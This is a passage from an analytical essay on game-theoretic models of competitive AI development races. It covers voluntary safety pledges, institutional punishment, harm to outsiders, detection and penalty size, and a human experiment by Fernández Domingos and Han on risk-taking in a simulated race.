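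| Risk of disaster, with s = 1.5 | Punishing all risk-taking | Punishing only broken pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Cheap, effective punishment suppresses much of the risk-taking that would benefit both developers | Developers mostly decline to pledge and openly take risks |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Unsafe conduct remains common over much of this range if punishment is costly to the punisher | Unsafe conduct is less common; developers who pledge and punish cheats do best in the lower part of the range |
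| Above 0.78 | Developers are mostly safe | Developers are mostly safe, usually without pledging |

Pledges work because the payoffs give developers a reason to join when the risk is high and to stay out when it is low. At a risk of 0.6, two developers who keep a pledge gain 50 each, minus any cost of making it, while two without a pledge both take risks and gain 30 each. At a risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers gain 60 each, while two safe ones gain 50 each. The regulator therefore doesn't have to estimate the risk, because developers decide for themselves whether to join.

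Institutional punishment produced similar results. When the researchers halved the penalty, so that it reduced an offender's speed by 0.5 instead of 1, punishing everyone suppressed less low-risk work, but both policies were less effective in the middle range. An earlier paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), found that rewarding safe developers did not cause over-regulation the way punishment could.

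"Voluntary" in the 2021 paper's title means that developers can choose whether to join. Once they join, the pledge binds them. The researchers call sanctions "essential" and suggest that legal contracts could make the pledges binding. They describe their proposal as closer to law than to ordinary soft law, meaning codes and guidelines that governments cannot directly enforce. The paper therefore supports voluntary entry into an enforceable agreement, but it does not support a promise with no penalty, such as the White House accord, or one that a company can cancel just before it becomes burdensome to keep.

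### Testing the model's assumptions

The most serious omission is harm to outsiders. An unsafe developer can lose its own winnings, but no one else is harmed. The 2019 paper includes a variant in which a disaster also harms the rival developer, and finds the same thresholds for a short race, but this variant still leaves out harm to the public. When the researchers describe low-risk corner-cutting as good for social welfare, they are averaging only the developers' gains.

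A small extension, which the paper does not include, shows how much this matters. Suppose that with probability p a race between two unsafe developers ends in a disaster that also costs outsiders h times the value of the prize. Safety is then better for developers and outsiders together when:

p > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h)

If outsiders lose nothing, h is zero and the threshold is unchanged. If they lose nine times the value of the prize, the threshold for s = 1.5 falls from 33% to about 3%. A 10% risk would then be much too high for society, but both developers would accept it and have no reason to pledge, so a voluntary agreement would fail when the public needed it. The model also leaves out the public's gains from faster progress, and including them would raise the threshold again. Even with both corrections, the developers' interests would not be a reliable guide to the public's.

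The 2021 model also assumes that a developer can see whether its rival cheated in the previous round, but real developers can conceal a great deal. The public learned of the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, for example, only because the company disclosed it. An agreement would need inspectors with regular access to each company's internal systems, or it would mostly catch developers that reported themselves. Han and colleagues included imperfect detection in their 2019 model, but it had no effect on the thresholds for a short race because a developer that was caught lost only one round's income, which was trivial compared with the prize.

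That result also shows why the size of the penalty matters. *Trust or Check?* (2026), a later model of developers and their users, similarly finds that unsafe development becomes attractive when the burden of complying is greater than the expected consequences of being caught, even if users start out vigilant. For example, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would not deter a developer that could save $10 million by skipping a test it had promised, even if the developer were certain to be caught.

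The punishment in the race model also suits the offence unusually well, because it takes away the speed that the cheating developer gained. A fine takes only money, and a leading developer may have plenty of it. The closest real equivalent would be an order to suspend a model or stop a training run. Thomas would give his proposed body the power to suspend a model, and the European Commission can already restrict a model's access to the European market. Rivals that punished each other this way would risk breaking antitrust law, which favours the version of the race model in which a public institution punishes cheating.

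Another assumption is that the race is short and has one large prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and ignoring the social context. Developers sometimes cooperate, for example by testing one another's models, and several companies can make money from similar products. If the loser of a race still earns a good income, it has less reason to take risks. Han and colleagues found that in a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, developers can be too cautious for their collective good. With the paper's standard values and no monitoring, developers who begin safely and then copy their rival's last move tend to prevail once the risk exceeds 0.25, although developers as a group would gain from taking risks up to 0.5. This result also ignores outsiders, so it only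 weakly supports encouraging companies to be less careful.

The model also assumes that developers copy whatever pays best. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put real people in a similar race. They analysed the choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, a safe choice moved a participant forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps, and unsafe choices also paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner received a bonus but could lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

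The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. This result fits poorly with the theory, because the researchers' own analysis of the game showed that the best strategies were different at those two levels of risk. People's general willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured separately, also did not predict how they played.

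The rival's conduct mattered more. When two participants were level and one had just played safely, that participant's odds of making an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. Participants who were ahead also tended to take fewer risks than those who were behind, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence about falling behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns do not prove cause and effect.

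The participants were also playing for small sums and could not harm anyone outside the game, so the experiment provides little evidence of how an executive would treat a risk to the public. It does suggest that a higher personal risk alone may not make competitors careful if they see a rival taking chances. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing the pressure to match risk-taking rivals through monitoring, coordination and credible commitments to develop technology safely.
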